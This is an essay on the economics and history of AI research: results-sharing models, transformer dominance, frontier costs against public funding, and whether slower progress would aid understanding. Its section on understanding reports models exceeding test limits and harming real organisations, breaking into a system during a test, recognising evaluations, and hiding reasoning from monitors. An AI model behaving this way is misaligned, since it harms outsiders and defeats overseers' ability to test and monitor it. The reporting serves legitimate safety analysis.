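Suppose everyone knows that an old method solves 50% of problems, but nobody knows whether a new method solves 60% or 40%. In fact it solves 60%. Two researchers both think the odds are 3 to 2 (1.5) that the new method is better, so each tries it on ten problems. A success is 1.5 times as likely if the new method is better (0.6 against 0.4), so each success multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5.

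The first researcher is unlucky and solves only three problems. That is four more failures than successes, so the odds that the new method is better fall to 1.5 / 1.5⁴, about 0.3, or a 23% chance. The second solves six, as expected. That is two more successes than failures, so the odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5², about 3.4, or a 77% chance.

If they keep their results to themselves, the first researcher goes back to the old method and the second continues with the new one. With ordinary luck, the second will soon have enough successes to persuade the first to try it again. If they share their results straight away, both see nine successes and eleven failures. The odds that the new method is better are 1.5 / 1.5², about 0.67, or a 40% chance, so both go back to the old method. They learn nothing about the new method by using the old one, so they never discover their mistake.

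The table gives the chance that both researchers abandon the better method after one round, for this problem and for two easier ones.

| The new method's true success rate | Problems each researcher tries | If they share results | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (they think it is 60% or 40%) | 10 | 13% | 3% |
| 60% (they think it is 60% or 40%) | 100 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 80% (they think it is 80% or 20%) | 10 | 0.06% | 0.004% |

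Secrecy wastes time even in the hard case, because there is a 28% chance that only one of the two researchers gives up on the better method. That researcher then works on the worse method until the two talk.

Zollman simulated larger groups in which each scientist saw only certain colleagues' results. Scientists arranged in a circle, who each saw only their two neighbours' results, found the better method more often than scientists who all saw everything, but they took much longer. Among groups of six, those that were most often right had very few connections between members, and the fastest had nearly all the connections possible.

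*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) found that the benefit of sharing less depends on how hard the problem is. Zollman had compared methods with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better rate to 51%, in groups of six who made 1,000 tries each per round, the advantage of sharing only with neighbours in a circle fell to about 2 percentage points. At 53% it had effectively disappeared. Sharing less also helped larger groups very little. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original rates, those who shared everything were right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while those in a circle were always right but took 1,977.

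They conclude that cutting communication is poor advice, because scientists can't know beforehand whether their problem is hard enough for less communication to help. Recruiting more people or collecting more data protects better against bad luck. They do accept a weaker claim, which holds across many such models, that a field does better if its members keep disagreeing for a while before settling on one method.

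### Which kind of problem is AI?

AlexNet's victory was an easy case to judge. Researchers ran little risk of choosing the wrong method for recognising images, because AlexNet had beaten the next best entry by a wide margin and anyone could enter the contest again the following year.

Choosing a design for the largest models is probably closer to Zollman's hard case. Only a handful of companies can afford a full-sized training run, they can't repeat it many times, and small experiments may miss advantages that appear only at scale. One disappointing run could put everybody off a good design. But in Zollman's model a method's success rate never changes, which is false in AI. Neural networks were a poor choice for most practical purposes in 1975 and an excellent one in 2012, largely because computers had improved. Researchers who drop a method can return to it when conditions change, as they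 did with neural networks.

Chollet's two complaints therefore partly conflict. He wants companies to publish more and researchers to try more approaches, but if OpenAI had published GPT-4's methods in 2023, many laboratories would probably have copied them, and the field might have become narrower still. The study of genetically engineered mice suggests the opposite effect, since easier access brought in newcomers and new directions. The difference may be that those scientists gained a tool they could use for their own questions, whereas the scientists in Zollman's model learn only which method seems to be winning. Frontier labs now publish their scores but keep their methods private, so everyone can see that large transformers perform best, but few people can inspect and modify the best ones to try something new.

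Openness also helps when some members of a community only want to persuade the others of their own view. Zollman's original model has no such members, but Rosenstock and colleagues cite a version by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner that includes them, and in it well-connected groups do better. Companies that sell LLMs have an obvious interest in persuading people that LLMs are the right approach.

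### Has the field had enough of transformers?

Some of the people who built the present approach to AI think it has crowded out other approaches. Llion Jones, one of the transformer's eight inventors, told a conference in October 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers and had drastically cut the time he spent on them. According to VentureBeat, he said the money and talent pouring into AI had somehow narrowed the research. He said investors wanted returns, and anyone doing standard work had to assume that three or four other groups were doing much the same thing. He compared the present to the years before 2017, when researchers kept making small improvements to recurrent networks, until the transformer made that work irrelevant.

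Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, made a similar complaint to Dwarkesh Patel the following month. He said scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone did the same thing and there were now more companies than ideas. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thought the field was returning to research with much bigger computers.

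Both men know the field extremely well, and both run companies that are betting on new ideas. Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo, and Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence. Their testimony also concerns pressure more than the source of funding. Jones recalled that the transformer grew out of lunch conversations at Google, where management didn't press the eight researchers to work on a particular project or to publish. A company therefore gave them the freedom he misses, and he says that academics now choose safe, publishable projects too.

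Others think the field was right to concentrate. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, general methods that used more computation had repeatedly beaten programs into which researchers had built human knowledge. In 2017, two prizewinners had compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why it worked. According to Koch and Peterson, Yann LeCun replied that avoiding methods nobody yet understands, even though they work better, is like looking for lost keys under a street light.

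Koch and Peterson themselves say that the best argument for the monoculture may be that it has brought the field closer to its original goal of general AI. That argument has become stronger since they wrote. Chollet had told them that returns were already diminishing, and that hundredfold increases in the cost of training had made models perhaps twice as good. Models built on transformers have improved enormously since then. In an interview with the Japanese bank MUFG, Jones pointed to major advances in programming and said there was still "enormous value" to extract from transformers. Some of the improvement came from a new idea rather than greater size. Researchers working within the dominant approach found that they could train models to reason at length before answering.

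These successes show that the concentration produced results, but not that it was the best choice. Jones thinks transformers work so well that people have stopped looking for something better, and that a field with this much money could afford to work on transformers and look for alternatives.

### What a neglected approach would have to show

Researchers can test whether the field lost something by dropping a known approach, but they can't test ideas that nobody has had.

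Supporters who say an approach was neglected would first need to show that it received too little effort, and didn't fail after a fair trial. Symbolic AI is a weak example of neglect, because it had most of the money and prestige for about 25 years. Support vector machines are also a weak example, because they were popular for a decade or more before neural networks overtook them.

They would also have to compare the approach with transformers at several sizes, with the same compute and equally careful tuning. A comparison at only one size can make the approach look better or worse than it is. Suppose a neglected design needs four times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same score in a small experiment, but this ratio halves each time the experiment gets ten times bigger. The design would match the transformer at a hundred times the original size and beat it beyond that, but a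 researcher who ran only the small experiment would reject it.

The comparison should count arithmetic operations as well as hours and dollars. If an approach needs fewer operations but takes longer, as capsule networks might, the chips could be the reason, and its supporters would have to estimate what suitable chips would have cost. The comparison should also account for when an approach would become useful. One that would first be useful in 2035 may be worth funding, but dropping it hasn't made AI less advanced in 2026.

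The first demonstration of an idea doesn't have to be expensive. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet needed only two GPUs and that the transformer paper's experiments used no more than 64, which many universities and small companies could afford today. If a much better approach had been within easy reach since 2020, one of the many thousands of researchers outside the frontier labs would probably have produced a striking small-scale result by now. The absence of such a result is only moderate evidence against a large loss, since some advantages don't show up in small experiments.

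Merity's LSTM nearly matched a transformer of its own size, but that small result isn't enough to show it would keep up with more compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison, LSTMs fell further behind transformers as compute increased. They used an ordinary LSTM without Merity's added attention, so his version still hasn't had the same test.

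## Could universities or public programmes have built today's systems?

Backpropagation, AlexNet and attention all came partly or wholly from universities, so academics can find important ideas. Turning such ideas into something like GPT-4 also takes money for a great deal of compute and for a large team that stays together for years.

### One training run and a year of CERN

CERN, the model Hassabis would have liked for AI research, is one of the most expensive scientific collaborations in the world. Its 25 member states owe it 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, according to CERN, and its associate members owe another 44 million. At $1.25 to the franc, the total is about $1.6 billion.

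The largest training run whose size outsiders have been able to estimate is the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts its cost at $490 million, whether it assumes that xAI rented the chips for an estimated 246 million GPU-hours or bought them and used up part of their working life. The number of hours is uncertain because it is based on vague public statements by xAI.

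CERN's income would therefore pay for three such runs a year, but a final training run comes after many experiments and failed attempts. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025. The table compares these sums with CERN's income. The figures for the GPT models come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and those for Anthropic's recent spending come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

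| | Cost | Compared with CERN's income for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, final training run | $50,000 | 0.003% |
| GPT-3, final training run | $2.1 million | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, final training run | $41 million | 2.6% |
| Grok 4, final training run | $490 million | 31% |
| Anthropic, compute for training and research in 2025 | $4.1 billion | 2.6 times |
| Anthropic, all compute in the third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | 6 times |
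| OpenAI, all compute planned for 2026 | $50 billion | 31 times |

The first four rows leave out salaries and experiments. (Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.) The last two rows include the cost of running models for customers, much of which a research laboratory could avoid.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and its spending has grown about fourfold a year, which implies roughly $1.7 billion in 2024. An organisation with CERN's income could therefore have matched Anthropic's compute until about 2024 if it had spent on almost nothing else, but it could not do so now. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) quotes projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for a single leading model in late 2027, which might take all of CERN's income for a year or more.

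### Public money was available for GPT-4

Governments could easily have afforded to train the earlier models. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the American government spent about $20.5 billion on AI between 2013 and 2024. This included about $1.2 billion in 2020, nearly 600 times the cost of GPT-3's final training run, and $4 billion in 2022, about 100 times the cost of GPT-4's.

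But the government had divided more than three-quarters of the money into 22,364 grants, with a median of $304,000. The median grant would have paid for GPT-2 six times over, but for only a seventh of GPT-3. Small grants work well for trying many ideas, but building a model like GPT-4 would require a funder to concentrate the money.

The American government also had a suitable machine. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, cost about $600 million and has nearly 38,000 GPUs. It opened fully to researchers in April 2023, the month after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Running at 30% of its top speed for this kind of arithmetic, Frontier could have done the work in about two months. But scientists from many fields share Frontier, and they would have had to give up nearly all their time on it.

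Companies have since moved well ahead of universities and public programmes in computing power. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the hardware cost of the leading machines nearly doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, and companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing power rose from 40% to 80%.

### Four GPUs each

Ordinary academics have access to far less computing power than a national laboratory. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a survey of academics who work on AI, found that a typical one could use four GPUs for days at a time, and that 85% of respondents had no budget for renting more in the cloud. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million GPU-hours, which would take about 7,000 years on four GPUs.

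A whole department could not do much more. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that an American computing department at the 90th percentile spends $45.5 million a year on research. GPT-4's final training run would have cost nearly a full year of that spending, and Grok 4's more than ten years. One of the academics surveyed in 2024 expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 GPUs soon, but even those would take almost three years to train Grok 4.

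Academics can still do a lot of research with four GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that four was also the median among accepted conference papers on large, general-purpose models. Institutions with more computing power tended to produce more highly cited work, but some highly cited papers came from institutions with little. *$100K or 100 Days* also showed that careful engineering can help. Another group had trained a billion-parameter language model on 64 GPUs in three days, and the paper showed how to train it on four GPUs in 18 days, using about a third as much GPU time in total. That model is still smaller than the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

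Of the notable AI models on Epoch AI's list for 2025, Stanford HAI counts 93 from companies, two from universities and five from collaborations between the two. The United States is setting up a permanent National AI Research Resource to give academics more compute, but the amounts so far are small. Allen and Taufer report that in September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for the centre that will run it. Anthropic now spends about three times that on compute every day.

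In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) conclude that universities can't compete with companies at the frontier and shouldn't try. They want universities to focus on judging the quality of research and tracking where knowledge comes from. That may be sensible advice for 2026, but it doesn't show what universities could have done in 2020, when training the leading model cost about as much as a university might spend on a good microscope.

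### Where new researchers go

People are harder to count than chips, but the Computing Research Association asks North American universities each year where their new PhDs have gone. According to Stanford HAI, 65% of those who specialised in AI went into industry in 2024, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. (A chart in the same report gives 63%, apparently because it also includes people who were self-employed or out of work.)

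| New AI PhDs in the United States and Canada | 2010 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to companies | 76 | 280 | 288 |
| Went to universities | 72 | 79 | 145 |

Companies took nearly all the growth in new PhD hires until 2022, and universities have taken most of it since. Universities recruited fewer new PhDs than in 2010 in nine of the next ten years, with a low of 42 in 2015, but by 2024 they were recruiting twice as many as in 2010. These figures exclude the senior professors whom companies hired, often with much of their laboratory.

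The 65% is also weak evidence that a public programme would have lacked staff. If companies had never begun hiring AI researchers in large numbers, most of the people they hired would have needed other jobs, and some would gladly have worked in a public laboratory. But high salaries probably drew many of them into AI. The number of new AI PhDs roughly tripled between 2010 and 2024, and the field would probably have grown more slowly if it had offered only academic pay.

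### Four public programmes

Governments have tried to steer AI research several times, on very different scales.

| Programme | Aim | Public money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain after the Lighthill report, 1973–83 | To stop paying for general-purpose AI and robots | Cuts to an already small field | Some leading researchers left the country or the subject |
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | To build computers that reason by logic and understand ordinary language | About ¥55 billion ($400 million) | Working machines that hardly anyone wanted |
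| Strategic Computing, United States, 1983–93 | To build intelligent machines for the armed forces, including a driverless vehicle | About $1 billion | No general machine intelligence, but advances in parallel computing and speech recognition |
| CIFAR's neural network programme, Canada, from 2004 | To support research on how brains and machines learn to see | Less than $400,000 a year at first | Helped to revive neural networks |

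Lighthill supported industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but thought that work on general-purpose robots had failed because the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively as a problem gets bigger. The cuts that followed hurt Britain. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, took his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978 and left for California because he couldn't find a suitable job at home. He continued the same research there, so his move shows how a country can lose its place in a field, but it is little evidence of whether the field as a whole slowed down.

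Edinburgh also helped to develop Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and Japan's planners built the Fifth Generation project around the same approach. The project met many of its technical goals. By 1992 its largest machines contained hundreds of processors and could make more than 100 million logical inferences a second. But they were still far from being able to hold a conversation. By then ordinary computers had also become fast and cheap enough that few customers had any reason to buy special ones, and the government gave the project's software away.

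Strategic Computing had more money and several goals. Its driverless vehicle reached about 20 kilometres an hour on a test road, and the programme's managers cut much of the AI research in the late 1980s when progress disappointed them. The speech-recognition contests that Koch and Peterson describe were a small part of the programme, but they mattered more than its grander projects.

The Japanese and American programmes are weak evidence that public programmes can't build advanced AI, because nobody could have trained even AlexNet on the computers of the 1980s, and private firms did badly as well. Many companies that sold expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to problems such as diagnosing faults, failed at about the same time. The two programmes do show the danger of committing a large budget to one plan for ten years. Both relied heavily on symbolic methods, which most experts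 favoured in the early 1980s, and a public programme launched in 2005 might well have made the equivalent mistake.

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that gets much of its money from Canadian governments, took the opposite approach. In 2004 it let Hinton, by then in Toronto, set up a group with Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others who still believed in neural networks. Most of the group's budget paid for members to meet and work together, while other grants covered their salaries and students. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, which renewed interest in the subject. Hinton's laboratory produced AlexNet in 2012, and Bengio's introduced the attention mechanism in 2014.

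People remember CIFAR because the research it funded succeeded. Other funders have presumably backed small groups with unfashionable ideas that came to nothing, and nobody has counted those failures. CIFAR's money may also have made less difference than it seems, because the Swiss group that won the traffic-sign contest in 2011 was not part of the programme. But the programme cost so little that it was excellent value if it brought the revival of neural networks forward by even a few months.

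The four cases differ in ways that could explain their results as much as the programmes themselves do. For example, Japan had strong chip makers, the United States had most of the leading AI researchers, and Canada could recruit people whom other countries had trained. The cases make it plausible that public funders are good at sustaining research on an idea at low cost. None of the programmes tried to build a large language model, so the cases don't show whether a public body could have built one.

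### The models that public bodies did build

BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022, was the first serious attempt at this. More than 1,000 volunteer researchers worked on it through BigScience, a project coordinated by the company Hugging Face. The French state gave them computing time worth about €3 million on a public supercomputer near Paris. They trained the model on 384 GPUs for three and a half months, using text in 46 human languages. It has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3.

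BLOOM scored about 39% on MMLU, compared with 44% for GPT-3 and 69% for PaLM, a Google model from April 2022. So BLOOM was more than two years behind the best models, although it had cost about as much as GPT-3. It lagged partly because the BigScience team had sized it by OpenAI's rule for balancing network size and training text. DeepMind published a correction to that rule in March 2022, a few weeks after BLOOM's training began, and a company with more money could have started again.

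Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version, with 70 billion parameters, did about as well on a set of general language tests as a Meta model of the same size from July 2024, but was much weaker at mathematics and programming. It also fell well short of GPT-4's March 2023 level on many tasks, which puts it at least two and a half years behind the best closed models. Its makers used about 6 million GPU-hours, one-fortieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. They also had other priorities, including covering more than 1,000 languages and leaving out websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use them.

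The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has come closest to the frontier. Since 2024 it has published the OLMo series of models with all their training data and code. OLMo 3, released in November 2025, has only 32 billion parameters. It scored 78.1% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for American schools, while the best model in Stanford HAI's comparison scored 95.7%. R1, an open-weight model from China's DeepSeek, had scored 70% in January 2025, and an updated version scored 87.5% in May. On that test, OLMo 3 was between six months and a year behind. The gap was probably wider on the long, varied tasks that businesses pay for.

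Without AI companies, the delay could have been longer or shorter than these gaps. It could have been longer because public projects have relied on companies' work. BLOOM, Apertus and OLMo all use the transformer, which came from Google, and Ai2 trained OLMo 3 partly on worked answers that companies' models had generated. But governments had little reason to pay for a leading model when companies were already building several, and they might have done more otherwise. In 2025 the NSF and the chip maker Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years, which is one of the largest awards of its kind but equals only about a day and a half of Anthropic's present spending on compute.

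Gaps of about six months to two and a half years or more are smaller than one might expect, given how much less money public teams had. This suggests that they mainly lacked resources and were competent enough to use them.

### The same discovery in two places

The management scholar Michaël Bikard compared universities and companies more directly in *Made in Academia* (2018). He looked for cases in which a university team and a company team had published the same scientific discovery at about the same time, then counted how often later patents cited each paper. Inventors were 23% less likely to cite the university team's paper.

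The discovery was the same in each pair, so its quality can hardly explain the difference. Bikard thinks inventors are short of time and assume that academic work will be less useful to them. If he is right, people might be slower to use discoveries from an academic field than the same discoveries from a commercial one. Paul Werbos's thesis on backpropagation, which hardly anybody noticed for a decade, might be an example. But the bias may depend on having company research to compare with, and if universities had done nearly all the research, inventors would have had to read their papers.

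*The Complementary Contributions of Academia and Industry to AI Research* (2024), by Lizhen Liang and three co-authors, examines 25 years of AI papers. Teams made up entirely of company researchers were several times more likely to produce a model that set a new record, and their papers were more likely to be highly cited. Purely academic teams wrote most of the papers and were several times more likely to combine earlier work in unusual ways. These differences remained when the study controlled for subject, team size and members' prestige.

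This fits a division of labour in which universities try unusual combinations of ideas and companies make the successful ones work on a large scale. Yet unusual combinations of references are only a rough sign of originality, and many unusual papers lead nowhere. Companies' lead in setting records could also come mostly from their computers, and Liang and colleagues can't say what academics would have achieved with the same equipment.

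Houssard found that teams mixing academic and company researchers did better than others with both their papers and their code. In Liang and colleagues' data, though, such teams' papers were much like those of companies and lacked most of the originality of academic papers.

### Why OpenAI stopped being only a charity

OpenAI is the closest thing to a test of whether a non-profit could have stayed at the frontier. When it set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and in attracting talented people. It initially capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and the non-profit stayed in control.

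Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, later sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose. His emails, which OpenAI published in 2024, support its argument about cost. In December 2018 he told OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." According to OpenAI, the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors, although its founders had announced pledges of $1 billion.

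When the case came to trial in 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, up from $30 million in 2017, according to a Bloomberg report listed in *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race*. Brockman had an interest in showing that donations could not have been enough, but Epoch AI also gives about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its figure for 2025. The 2017 figure is less certain. OpenAI's tax return for that year shows $7.9 million for cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so Brockman's $30 million may have included other things.

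Either way, no charity could have kept up with a rise in spending from $30 million to $50 billion in nine years, which means doubling about every ten months. It is less clear that a charity would have fallen behind in the first few years after the change. The roughly $135 million that donors had given would have covered the cost of GPT-3's final training run more than 60 times, or GPT-4's three times, but not several years of salaries and experiments as well. A non-profit that raised the full $1 billion its founders had announced could probably have built GPT-3, and perhaps GPT-4.

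OpenAI's leaders and Musk agreed about the cost because they shared the goal of keeping up with Google. In the same email, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant alongside DeepMind at zero unless there was a dramatic change. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to seek investors if it wanted to keep competing, but that does not show that the research itself required billions of dollars a year in 2019.

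### Would a slower field have needed so much money?

People who would have preferred a slower, more academic field can reply that it would not have needed such sums so soon, because the cost of repeating an old result falls quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that developers in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to train a model that would have cost them tens of millions three years earlier. The cost of using AI has fallen even faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

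The length of the delay depends on how much a public programme could spend. GPT-3's final training run cost $2.1 million, and GPT-4's cost about 20 times as much. If the only saving came from the price of compute, which halves roughly every two years, a programme that could never spend more than $2.1 million on a run would have had to wait a little under nine years to match GPT-4's. If training costs fell tenfold every three years, which roughly matches the estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?*, it would have waited about four.

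The shorter wait is probably too optimistic, because companies paid for much of the work that made training cheaper. They bought the chips Nvidia designed for AI and discovered many of the savings, including the one from DeepMind's corrected rule. A field without their money would have had to find those savings itself. Roodman's figure is even less suitable, since it measures the cost of using existing models.

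*Sovereign by necessity?* doubts that falling costs help a country that wants its own frontier model, because the frontier will have moved on by the time the country can afford today's best model. That is a serious problem for a government that waits while others race, but it would not have been one if everybody had gone slowly. To keep everybody slow, however, governments would have needed some way to stop a company from doing what OpenAI did in 2020, when the final training run cost only about $2 million.

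## Would a slower field understand its systems better?

Hassabis would have waited another ten or twenty years for AGI so that scientists could understand each step. But understanding a system can mean predicting what it usually does, explaining how it works, or knowing when it is dangerous, and these can come decades apart. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before John Vane explained, in 1971, how it works. His explanation did not reveal that aspirin can be dangerous for children with flu, which doctors learned only around 1980.

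"Better understood" is just as ambiguous for AI. It can mean that developers can predict a model's behaviour before training it, that they can explain what happens inside it, or that they can rule out dangerous behaviour.

### Predicting a model before training it

Developers can forecast very well how accurately a model will predict text. The error falls smoothly as compute grows, so a laboratory can train some small models, fit a curve to their errors and extend it to larger ones. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had forecast the model's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Competition encourages this kind of understanding, because a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run wants to know what it will get.

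But nobody can predict everything the model will be able to do from that error. OpenAI's report gave the example of a reasoning test on which larger models had done worse, until GPT-4 did well. Even a finished model is hard to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It could not, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so.

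Predicting what a model will choose to do is even harder. That summer the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking skills with the internet switched on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic blamed this and some similar incidents partly on poor security and partly on two tendencies in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had already described both tendencies in documents about earlier models (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), but evidently nobody expected them to affect outsiders in a fifth of the runs.

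Some researchers now work directly on forecasting what extra training will do to a model. Transluce, a group that studies model behaviour, published a paper on this in November 2026, *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction*.

### Explaining what happens inside

For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely, by splitting them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had turned to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into words was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made much the same change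 a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues.

The explanations researchers have are often good but cover very little. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why one of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives wrong answers to people who seem to want to do harm. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model got all of them right, but when a sentence before the question suggested a harmful purpose, it got only 48% right. The researchers traced the fall to a single internal pattern connected with refusing, which made the model pay less attention to the correct answer. When they suppressed that pattern, the score rose to 93%. This is a proper causal explanation, but it covers only one habit on one kind of question, in a model that was by then a year old.

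The tools are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version of a method for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The new version groups the model's internal states, mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings, and finds the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably.

Newer models are also getting harder to check by reading the reasoning they write before they answer, which is a common way to monitor them. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model.

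### Ruling out danger

In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims that their makers did not intend. In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

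If they are right, the main reassurance gets weaker every time the models improve. A year earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had called a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The rating has since risen to "low", though the two reports cover somewhat different risks, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

One problem is that models can recognise tests. When Anthropic looked for misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in an evaluation. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns that represented this idea, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. In a talk,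 *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the Sonnet 4.5 work had influenced his own team's change of direction.

Cotra, who works at METR, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks companies should publish far more of their evidence. Rivals could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists, who have less to gain from speed, could check the companies' conclusions. Chollet, Fletcher and Khan want openness mainly because they expect faster progress, but Cotra's argument is a good reason to think openness would also make AI better understood. Slower research would not have made public the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far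 AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

### Explanations arrive late

A slower field might understand its systems better because explaining a behaviour takes time. Researchers have to notice the behaviour, build a tool to study it, use the tool and persuade other people that the result is right. These steps happen in order, so adding staff does little to speed them up. Meanwhile, companies replace their models within months.

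In January 2026, for example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real computer system during a test in which it had been told it had no internet access. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found out in August. It published its analysis in September, when Mythos 5 had been out since June. METR's review of the risk from the July models appeared on 20 October. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later.

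How much a slower pace would help depends on whether researchers' understanding grows with time or with new models. If they learn at a steady rate whatever models are available, a field that advanced half as fast would have twice as long to study before reaching any given level of capability, and would understand twice as much when it got there. If they learn mainly by studying new models, halving the pace would also halve the rate of learning, and the field would reach the same level later with the same understanding. Gan's model of racing labs assumes a steady rate.

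OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted part of the case for slowing down. Cotra reports that after the incidents of 2026, both companies tried to improve safety by slowing some of their reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward.

AI may also widen the gap between capability and understanding. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought this was mostly because AI was helping with the research. AI helps with understanding too. For example, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million test records when it searched for more incidents. But "raise this score" is a much clearer instruction than "explain this model", so AI assistants may speed up capability research more than research into how models work.

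### Alchemy

Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, compared the field to alchemy in December 2017. Rahimi made the comparison at the field's largest conference, in a speech accepting an award for a paper they had published ten years earlier.

He accepted that machine learning had uses, as alchemy did. Alchemists had found ways to work metals, dye cloth and make glass, but they also thought they could turn lead into gold. He thought poorly understood methods were fine for sharing photographs but not for systems that run health care or shape public debate. One of his examples was a network that stopped working because another team had changed the way a piece of software rounded numbers. Its error rate went from under 25% to 99.97%, and the engineers did not know why.

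Another was batch normalisation, a 2015 method that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers. Nearly everyone used it because it made training faster. Its inventors thought it worked by stopping each layer's inputs from drifting during training, but Rahimi complained that nobody had shown this. Five months later, four researchers at MIT tested the idea by adding noise that made the inputs drift more. The network still trained about as fast, so the accepted explanation was probably wrong. The correction took three years, although any university could have afforded the experiment.

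Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, giving examples such as the telescope, the aeroplane and the steam engine. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because a preference for methods with mathematical guarantees had already led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years.

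### What the steam engine shows

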